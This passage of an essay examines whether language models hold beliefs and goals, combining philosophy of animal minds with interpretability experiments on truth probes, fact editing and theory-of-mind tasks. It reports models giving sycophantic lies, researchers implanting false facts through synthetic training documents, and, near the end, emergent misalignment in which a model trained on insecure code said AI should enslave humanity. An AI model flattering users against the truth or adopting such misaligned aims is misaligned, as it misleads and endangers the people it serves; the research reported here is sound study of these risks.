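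Still, what training rewards doesn't settle what a model represents. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representing physics could be an efficient way to predict the words in a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, yet people can track the truth.

One could test a model by changing which evidence is reliable. Suppose a prompt contains ten extracts from the clinic's website saying that it closes on Tuesdays, and one photograph caption saying that the notice on the door gives Thursdays. The prompt then adds that nobody has updated the website for years. If the variable represents the closing day, it should switch to Thursday, but if it only summarises what most of the text says, it should stay at Tuesday. Goldstein and Levinstein note that models can adapt to new information in a prompt even though their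 parameters don't change during a conversation. They use this to answer the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that believing something requires being able to give it up in response to strong evidence.

### Belief and desire come as a pair

Even a variable that represents the closing day might be a belief, a goal or a mere supposition, depending on how it combines with other states. Bennett's *How to read minds in behavior* (1991, in Whiten, ed.) starts from the principle that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. We can therefore infer what an animal believes from its behaviour only if we know what it wants, and vice versa.

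This leaves room for absurd explanations. For example, one could say that a monkey screams at an eagle because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the bird fall dead. Bennett says two things limit such explanations. An animal's beliefs have to fit what it could have learned from its surroundings, and its basic desires stay fairly constant unless something changes them, as a large meal changes the desire for food.

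The clinic shows how belief and desire depend on each other. Suppose that it closes on either Tuesday or Thursday, and that a model has to choose one of those days for a booking:

| | Goal: a patient sees the doctor | Goal: painters work in empty rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it closes on Tuesday | Books Thursday | Books Tuesday |
| Believes it closes on Thursday | Books Tuesday | Books Thursday |

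A booking for Tuesday fits two of the four combinations of belief and goal, so it doesn't show which belief the model has. Averaging over the two goals doesn't help either. Changing the goal reverses the belief's effect on the booking, so the model books Tuesday half the time whichever belief it has. If the model merely had Tuesday in mind as a topic, it should be more likely to mention Tuesday in all four cases.

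Bennett doesn't count these combinations, but the count works like the one for links. If *b* possible beliefs combine freely with *g* possible goals, *b* + *g* states produce *b* × *g* courses of action. Ten beliefs and ten goals give 100 courses of action from 20 states. As with links, there are no fewer states than courses of action if there are two of each or only one goal.

This count also leads to predictions. Suppose that the clinic could close on any of the five weekdays, and that the model might have to book painters for the closed day, a cleaner for the working day before, a delivery for the day after or an inspection for two days after. That makes 20 combinations of belief and goal, each with its own course of action. An experimenter could test the painters goal with all five beliefs and the other three goals with just one of those beliefs, for eight tests in all. The model's choices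 in the other 12 cases should then follow from those eight, whereas if it had 20 separate rules, they could be anything.

We can test for a goal in the same way. Suppose a model praises the clinic whenever the subject comes up, and so seems to want it to stay open. The praise could be just a style. If the model has that goal, it should draft a petition when it learns that petitions work, and fill empty appointments when it learns that the health service counts them. Above all, it should stop praising the clinic if it learns that praise will get the building sold.

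Experimenters can give a language model almost any goal by instruction, which makes its beliefs easier to measure than an animal's. But as Goldstein and Levinstein note, the model may not have such a goal apart from the user's prompt. To show that the model has a goal of its own, experimenters would have to find that the goal affects what the model does under many instructions that don't mention it.

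A simple device can pass this test. A thermostat with 50 possible readings and 20 possible settings responds correctly to 1,000 combinations using 70 states. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, though not a belief or a desire in the ordinary sense. The second count doesn't separate people from thermostats, although it does separate beliefs and goals from topics. A thermostat would do badly on the first count, however, because it has only one source of evidence and can do only one thing.

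### When every action serves the same end

Bennett also asks what would show that an animal wants another to *believe* something. Suppose a monkey calls when a predator is near. Its companions run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on where they are. The caller could have learned a long list of what they do in each situation, but a simpler explanation is that it expects them to do whatever is appropriate when a predator is near. That expectation looks like an idea about what they believe.

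But Bennett then notes that all these actions have the same result, which is that nobody gets eaten. The caller may have learned only that calling has this result, without thinking about beliefs. To rule that out, the information would need uses with nothing in common. He imagines an object that the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts, so that a call announcing it leads to no single result.

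Language models have a similar problem, because one result may explain nearly everything they do. People's ratings shape the models' training, so a good answer about the clinic, a good poem and good software all tend to earn approval. "It wants to please the user" could explain all three. But with only one goal, the second count shows no saving, and all the variety has to come from the model's beliefs about what will please. A more informative experiment would put approval in conflict with another goal the model might have, for example by having a user ask for praise of software that doesn't work.

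### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an inner state belief-like. The state in question marks sentences as true or false, and the model uses it to generate text. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
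| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when only the wording does | It marks a sentence and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write | Changing it has no effect on the model's answers |

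If one truth mark is the intervening variable that links eight subjects to five uses, it needs 13 links, while a separate mark for every pairing would need 40. Uniformity concerns the eight links from the subjects to the mark, and use concerns the five from the mark to what the model writes.

This truth mark is more general than the variable "closes on Tuesdays". For a single fact, most of the variation in stimuli falls under coherence, since a French question and a Chinese email are different wordings of the same thing. A model could have a separate variable for each fact and no common mark for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but a method researchers developed to read its beliefs about cities wouldn't work for its beliefs about medicine.

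Requiring accuracy and coherence helps distinguish a belief from a representation of a topic, which counting links doesn't do. A variable that represents the clinic as a topic is as active in "the clinic doesn't close on Tuesdays" as in "the clinic closes on Tuesdays", but a variable that represents a belief has to respond differently to the two sentences. Some methods for detecting beliefs have failed to make this distinction, including several that were over 80% accurate until Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences.

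They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. To check accuracy, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and nearly all the true ones are also easy to verify online. A variable that tracks "true and easy to verify online" could therefore pass the accuracy test. What most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent, so a variable that tracks it could pass the coherence test.

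Use could help exclude these, but it is the hardest standard to check, for the reason Bennett gave. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are equally useful to an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two will write different things. In one of their examples, a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry, the model should recommend the newspaper. That prediction assumes that the model is trying to help. The evidence for a belief would be stronger if the same alteration also had the right effect with a different goal. If the user wanted to get wet, the model should treat the umbrella and the apple as equally good choices.

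The standards apply only to belief. Chalmers observes that current methods for reading a network's inner states deal mostly with beliefs, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Researchers can check a model's belief about when a clinic opens against the clinic's actual hours, but they have no such record of what the model wants.

### Is a predictive pattern enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief or a goal requires any inner state. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and they best explain it. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

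For an interpretationist, a large reduction in links is direct evidence of belief, if the explanation also includes goals. The observer's explanation must have fewer links, but the network itself need not. *What are large language models doing* (Frankish 2024) similarly explains conversation through the speaker's reasons. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. An interpretationist would look for a belief and a desire that explain a model's replies as well as these explain a person's question.

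*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes a case where attributing an intention to a model would help. Models sometimes make up a new name for a new thing. If a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, it is hard to see how the name could refer to anything, since no person has used it. The difficulty disappears if the model intends to name that thing. Interpretationists can attribute this intention to the model without claiming that it is conscious or even intelligent.

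Bennett considers the hardest case for this view. Suppose we attribute a belief to an animal because one belief explains a wide range of its behaviour, and then discover that thousands of separate mechanisms in its brain each handle a different pairing of input and output. No single item is responsible for the pattern. Would we still say the animal has the belief? Bennett is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?", but leaves the matter open.

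A language model with 60 separate links for the clinic and one with a single variable could give identical answers today and differ only after retraining on a new closing day. An interpretationist can treat the two differently by counting their behaviour after retraining as part of the pattern. But then the pattern includes what the models would do if somebody altered them, and looking inside is often the quickest way to find that out.

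### What the inner state has to do

Representationalists, such as Dretske and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that a belief must be an inner state that represents something and has the right effects. For them, the fact that a shared variable reduces the number of links is only a reason to look for such a state. Bennett's animal with thousands of mechanisms would lack the belief, however well its behavior fit it.

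Goldstein and Levinstein examine several theories of what makes an inner state a representation. They conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable, goal-directed way that beliefs and desires require. They expect the question to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states.

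Chalmers says that most theories of mental content rely on a principle about information (what causes the state), a principle about use (what the state causes), or both. These are again the links into and out of an intervening variable. Many philosophers now combine the two principles, because information works well for perception but less well for ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

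He also distinguishes a belief someone holds even while asleep from a judgement they are actively making. In a network, the parameters would store the belief, and the activations would carry the judgement. "Closes on Tuesdays" can therefore refer to either one. Copying activations from one run to another, as in the earlier test with two clinics, changes only a judgement, while retraining the network can change the stored belief.

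Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that lists a model's goals and judgements as they occur. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move. The list would show a belief and a goal combining to produce an action, whereas the second count only lets researchers infer this from outside. No current method comes close to producing such a list. Chalmers also accepts a broader sense of "goal" and "belief" that doesn't require a mind, so he could count a suitable variable as a goal before anyone had settled whether language models have minds.

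*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that an inner state's function isn't enough to identify it as a belief, a desire or an intention, and that researchers must also study behaviour. Bennett's triangle supports this. Finding that a state makes the model book Tuesday doesn't show whether the state is about when the clinic closes or who needs the rooms.

### Whose belief is it?

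Another question is who has the belief. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a chatbot's beliefs and goals belong to a character the network is playing. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. The character claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it consistently. But if the user regenerates the final answer, the character may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. In that case, no state such as "the object is a mouse" connected those answers, although the character spoke as if it had an object in mind.

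In this example, consistent answers can mislead anyone who counts links from outside the model. Each answer only had to fit the earlier ones in the conversation, so the written text served as an intervening variable. A model that first wrote its choice in private notes would name the same object every time, but the variable would then be in the notes.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related objection from Shanahan and colleagues, that small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Each wording that produces an unexpected result is an exception that needs its own link, and with enough exceptions, a shared variable no longer reduces the number of links.

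They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Researchers would then have to count links within single conversations rather than combine results from thousands of them. The chimpanzee experiments had the same difficulty, but researchers can test the same language-model agent as many times as they want by copying the conversation.

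The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that a model that contradicts itself may be saying things it doesn't believe. This could be true, but it is too easy to defend after the fact. Testing it requires predicting which answer will please which user.

Beliefs may also belong to a network while goals belong to the characters it plays. For example, a network that plays a helpful receptionist and then a burglar could use the same variable for the clinic's closing day in both roles. The receptionist would avoid booking appointments on that day, and the burglar would choose it for a break-in. If retraining the receptionist on a new closing day also changed when the burglar broke in, that would be good evidence for this arrangement.

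## Evidence that language models connect questions and answers through belief-like states

No published experiment seems to cover all sixty combinations in the clinic example, but several cover a few. Some researchers look for a single state inside a network and change it. Others train a model on a new fact and test how much its answers to other questions change.

To read a state, researchers usually train a probe. They record a model's activations for perhaps a thousand sentences, half of them true, and give each activation a weight so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones. These weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth. But the model may not use that information, just as a child doesn't use the bones in their hand to know their age, even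 though a doctor can estimate it from an X-ray of them.

Probes test the links from prompts to a variable, but not the links from that variable to what the model writes. Researchers test those by changing the model's internal state. They push the activations along the direction that the probe found, or replace some of them with activations from another prompt, and see how the output changes.

### Swapping Texas for California

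In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single unit in a network usually responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate part of the first using units that are easier to interpret. These 30 million units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

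The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. To test this, the researchers suppressed the model's Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so an internal representation of Texas does affect the answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut that bypasses it.

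This shows a chain from one question to one kind of answer, like a chain from dry food through thirst to drinking. To show that the model's internal state for Texas is a hub, the same swap would also have to change other answers, such as what the model says about the governor of the state containing Dallas.

The experiment with languages comes closer. The model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in their simplified map of each prompt. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change only the language of the answer.

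Three stimuli therefore share these states, and each swap changed three responses, all single words. Two operations, two adjectives and three languages make 12 possible questions. A model with a separate rule for each question would need 12 rules, whereas a model that combines the parts freely needs only seven states.

The swap from "opposite" to "synonym" worked only when the researchers made the new features several times stronger than normal, which put the model in an unusual condition. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. In a broader, less selective test, they compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations and found many shared features in the middle layers, but few in the first and last ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more of this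 overlap than a smaller model.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic looks more like a collection of narrow rules. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate that the sum is near 92. A second path works like a memorised table, with separate entries for different pairs of final digits. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

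Yet the model can use each entry in many kinds of text. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a column of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in citations, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The rule covers very few numbers, but the model uses it in several formats. The same network can therefore have both narrow rules and shared variables, and an experimenter who varies only the format might miss how narrow the rules are.

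One response had no apparent connection to this feature. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, and when asked how it had added the numbers, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as a school textbook would.

### One mark for truth

A state that represents "small" or a sum isn't a belief that something is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way for every subject. Researchers have tested this by training a probe on one kind of statement and using it on another.

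*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. A probe's score was how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes scored above 95% on the kind of statement they were trained on and also did well on the other four.

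The probes failed on sycophantic lies, scoring about 55%. In these lies, the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims, for example, to have a doctorate in mathematics. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

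Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones. The combined probe's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if a model had a separate mark for each subject, a probe could add the marks together and give the right answer for every subject even though the network never combined them. Adding marks together can't explain why a probe trained only on definitions works on fiction, so the five kinds of statement probably share something. It could still explain the combined probe's success on sycophantic lies.

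It is less certain that the truth direction affects the model's answers. When the researchers pushed activations along a direction specific to one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. At least five kinds of stimulus share this general direction, but no response has been shown to depend on it. It may be information that researchers can read from the activations but that the model doesn't use.

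A probe's success also depends on which layer of the network it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes classified such sentences as true or false almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they labelled nearly all true sentences containing "not" as false and nearly all false ones as true. Probes at the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence well. This may explain some of the failures that Herrmann and Levinstein found when they added negated sentences.

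For statements that require calculation, such as a sum with several steps or "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, a truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts became unreliable. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. If that trend continues, results from small models will understate how consistently larger models represent truth.

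### Overwriting a fact

Another approach is to change one fact and see what else changes. The first methods searched for where a network stores a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and overwrote "Paris" with "Rome". Early tests mostly checked whether the edited model repeated the new fact, which a model with a separate link from each question to its answer could also do. Later tests checked whether the edited model drew simple logical conclusions from the new fact.

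Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a recent method of this type, AlphaEdit, on consequences further removed from the fact. One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three kinds of indirect test:

- a practical task, such as writing the code for a smart oven
- a question about a consequence, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs
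- a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It often changed one aspect or consequence of the fact without producing a coherent belief, and adding more edits for each fact didn't reliably help. We would expect this if each edit altered only a few links. But the method was designed for short statements about a subject and an object, and the researchers had to break long descriptions into such statements to use it. The model may therefore have a shared variable that the edits missed.

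### Forty thousand documents about cakes

Training on synthetic documents worked much better. A language model first wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the false fact were true. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time. The facts ranged from invented recent events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

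The trained models used most of the facts in all three indirect tests and in answers to direct questions, so one change in training affected four kinds of response. The practical tasks are the most informative because a request to write software looks quite different from a newspaper article. The false fact about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

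One weakness of this evidence is that the model may have learned some of the fact's consequences directly. Each set of documents came from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and the description included some of its likely consequences. In the clinic example, this would be like training the model on French emails that mention the new closing day and then counting French emails as evidence of spread.

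The comparison of training texts is ambiguous in the same way. The model answered direct questions equally well whether it was trained on paraphrases of the description or on varied documents, but the varied documents improved its performance on indirect tests much more. Varied documents may force the network to change a shared variable, because no single link fits them all, or they may change many separate links at once. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing every training document that mentions maintenance, for example, and checking whether the maintenance estimate still changes.

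The best format for training is also uncertain. *From Style to Facts* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 models generalised new facts much better from questions and answers than from articles. Slocum and colleagues found that invented conversations worked about as well as documents if the model also learned from the user's messages.

### Beliefs and pretences

Telling a model the false fact in its prompt also worked well on the indirect tests. Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The prompted model could refer back to the prompt for every task, so the written text served as the intervening variable, as it did in the game of twenty questions. The fact's influence on many tasks therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model believes the fact or only supposes it.

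The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained on documents mostly defended it, unless it was blatantly false. A model instructed to pretend that the claim was true also did well on direct questions but badly when asked to examine its reasoning. Longer reasoning made little difference to a trained model, Qwen3-32B, even when it wrote about a thousand words or word fragments before answering.

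The pattern had exceptions for some facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If one variable served both tasks, the answers should have agreed. When criticising the text, the model may use an older belief that the training left in place, and that belief would be a separate link to only one of the responses.

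The researchers also trained a probe on the models' activations for ordinary true and false statements. It mostly classed the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, whether the implanted facts came from training or from a prompt. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes could identify most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, which included all the invented events set after the model's original training ended. A probe's ability to detect a false fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The false documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have picked up traces of those words.

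### Twenty neighbouring statements

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure how training on a false fact spreads to related statements in two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It trained each model on three false facts: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is. Each fact had 20 related statements that should become more likely and 20 negations that should become less likely. The table gives the average change in the probability the probe assigned.

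| False fact | Parameters | The fact itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

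In the larger model, only the false fact about mathematics clearly spread. In the smaller model, all three false facts spread at least a little, but training also changed unrelated beliefs, so some of the spread was indiscriminate.

These results seem to support a shared variable much less than those from the 70-billion-parameter model, but the two sets are hard to compare. Some of the related statements were only loosely connected to the fact. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet hardly implies that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, so a sensible reader might not have changed their mind about that statement either. The experiment also used three very implausible facts, the kind that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to implant. Still, it shows that a large change in one belief can leave related beliefs almost unchanged, at least as measured by a probe.

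### Any fact in the prompt

Training a new model for every fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a labelled field of its prompt. They wrote roughly ten thousand false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on documents about each, with the relevant fact in the field. They then gave it facts it had never seen.

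An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except on events that happened after its original training. It did less well on practical tasks, where it often mentioned the prompt, and it gave in more easily when a user pushed back.

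If a network needed separate links for every fact and every use, training on ten thousand facts wouldn't help it use a new one. The improvement suggests that many facts share the same links to questions, consequences and estimates. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes them an easier test than facts from elsewhere, but the trend also held at a lower level for two public collections of false facts.

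To check whether the model was only pretending to believe a false fact, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from its middle layers into words. When the original model was given a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than for true facts. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which raised the belief rate further. But they warn that rewarding a model for sounding as if it believes something makes it harder to tell from its answers whether it does.

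### What Carla thinks is in the cup

All of these experiments concern the model's own belief-like states. Other researchers have tested whether a model also represents what a character in a story believes, which is closer to the question about chimpanzees.

The early evidence was purely behavioural. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts that in 2024 GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on forty specially written false-belief tasks, whereas GPT-3.5 had failed when such tasks were slightly changed. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), later models that reason in writing before they answer did well on nearly all the altered tasks but failed two. In one of these, a model described the altered story as a classic false-belief task and answered as if it were one, apparently applying a rule for a familiar kind of story.

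*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that, during training, Olmo 2 13B learned to track the situation in a story before it did well on false beliefs, and that it generally remained better at tracking situations. The model's answers also depended on verbs such as "thinks", which leave open whether a belief is true. If the model had only learned to expect a mistake after "thinks", it would be linking a word directly to an answer, without a belief-like state in between.

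*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which probes distinguished a character's belief from the facts of the story, using the activations of two models with 7 billion parameters. The probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. The book takes this to suggest that the belief-like states affect behaviour, but a probe can't show that. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* reports better evidence from the same researchers, who changed these activations and found large changes in the models' performance.

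That paper, by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, traces how Llama 3 70B answers such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the jar contains.

The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink label, "second", and then uses that label to find the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

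They tested this by copying activations from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the copied activations contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contained only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in its own story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", and copying from after layer 56 made it answer "tea". They used 80 pairs of stories. The answer "beer" is good evidence for the label, because copying the answer itself would never produce it.

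In other stories, a sentence states whether Carla can observe Bob. Replacing the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe" changed the model's answer about the jar from "unknown" to Bob's drink. Two kinds of cue, what Carla did and whom she could see, therefore affect the same response, which was the only one tested.

### The twin inside the network

Lurz's recipe is easy to apply to this experiment, though this application is new. On the mindreading hypothesis, the model answers "coffee" because it represents Carla as believing that the cup contains coffee. It attributes this belief to her because the text says that she filled the cup or could observe the person who did. On the twin hypothesis, the model uses the same information to produce the answer without representing her belief. It returns whatever drink the story connects with Carla, or with anyone she can observe.

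The lookbacks seem to do just what the twin describes. They keep a record of who filled what, and a sentence about visibility determines whose record they use. Nobody could look inside chimpanzees to see which hypothesis was right, but researchers have traced several of the steps in language models, and none of those steps needs a separate state for "believes".

This doesn't settle the matter in the twin's favour, because Halina's point about the theoretician's dilemma also applies inside a network: one can describe the parts of any mindreader without using the word "belief". The more useful test is whether the record has the other links a belief should have. If Carla thinks the cup contains coffee, she will offer it to someone who wants coffee, and she will be surprised if it turns out to be tea. Changing the record should then change the model's predictions about both the offer and the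 surprise, as well as what it reports.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* adds another kind of cue. Some stories say that Anna believes the cup is blue. In others, the model has to infer what Carol believes from the fact that she saw Anna paint the cup blue but didn't see Ben paint it red. The researchers found a small part of the activations that controlled the model's answer in the first kind of story, and another that controlled it in the second. In models without further training as assistants, each part had 74% to 97% as much control over answers in the other kind of story as over answers in its own.

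The two kinds of cue therefore largely share a state, but they still differ in the right way. In 200 stories, changing whom Carol saw changed the inferred belief 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, but adding a sentence about visibility did not change a stated belief. A twin that relies only on what characters can see doesn't cover stated beliefs, so it would have to become something like "the colour that the text connects with Anna". Again, the only response tested was naming a colour.

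### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

A broader counterpart of belief seems to fit the next result. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models pairs of sentences in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation or somebody's belief. They looked for a small part of the activations that selects which of the two colours the model reports.

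The selector was trained on one kind of context and tested on the others. Its average score was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, where 0 means it did no better than a random part of the activations and 1 means it did as well as on the context it was trained on. For example, a selector trained on "if things were different" contexts could change what a model said about Alice's belief.

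By Whiten's standard this is an impressive hub, since many kinds of context share it, but it isn't specific to minds. "What holds in this context" covers both a painting and a belief, just as "has eaten" connected several cues and predictions about a chimpanzee without being a mental state. Beliefs and pictures both represent things as being a certain way, and some researchers reserve the word "mindreading" for animals that understand this. The selector doesn't show that understanding, because it also works when the context is yesterday, which doesn't represent anything.

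Some evidence points to specialised mechanisms rather than a single general one. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for studying other models found separate "belief heads" in the Pythia models for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to others. These heads are parts of the network that move information between words, and disabling them confirmed that they had different functions. A general selector and specialised heads could both contribute to the same answer.

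### Reporting a colour and using it

In a further experiment, Steele and colleagues tested two responses instead of one. They told the model that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The model then had to say either what colour an object was or who should get it. They looked for one part of the activations that controlled the reported colour and another that controlled the choice of person. The table shows how often changing each part changed each response.

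| Model | Part that the researchers changed | Colour changed | Person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | The one that controls colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | The one that controls the person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | The one that controls colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | The one that controls the person | 29% | 100% |

The diagonal test from the chimpanzee example also applies here, with the two changes replacing the cues. For Qwen the products are 1.00 × 1.00 = 1 and 0.00 × 0.32 = 0, and for Falcon they are 1 and about 0.14. The products are unequal in both models, so a single variable downstream of both changes can't explain either result.

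A shared state for the colour could still exist earlier in the network, since both responses depend on the same colour word. In Qwen, the researchers worked mainly at layer 34 of 36, where the model has almost finished preparing its answer. In Falcon they worked at layer 13 of 22, and there the part that controls colour also changed the person about half the time. We would expect this if a shared state splits into separate routes as the model gets closer to writing. Repeating the test at every layer would show whether it does.

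## Evidence that shared variables drive goals and traits in language models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. If a network had a separate link from each kind of question to each kind of answer, this training should have changed only the code it wrote. A shared variable would explain the spread, but it could be a trait such as recklessness rather than a goal. A trait like that affects what people do whatever they are trying to achieve, while someone with a goal changes course on learning that something else would achieve it better.

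### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

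The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that the researchers also ran. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control is more informative because its code is nearly the same as the code that did produce the effect but implies something different about whoever wrote it.

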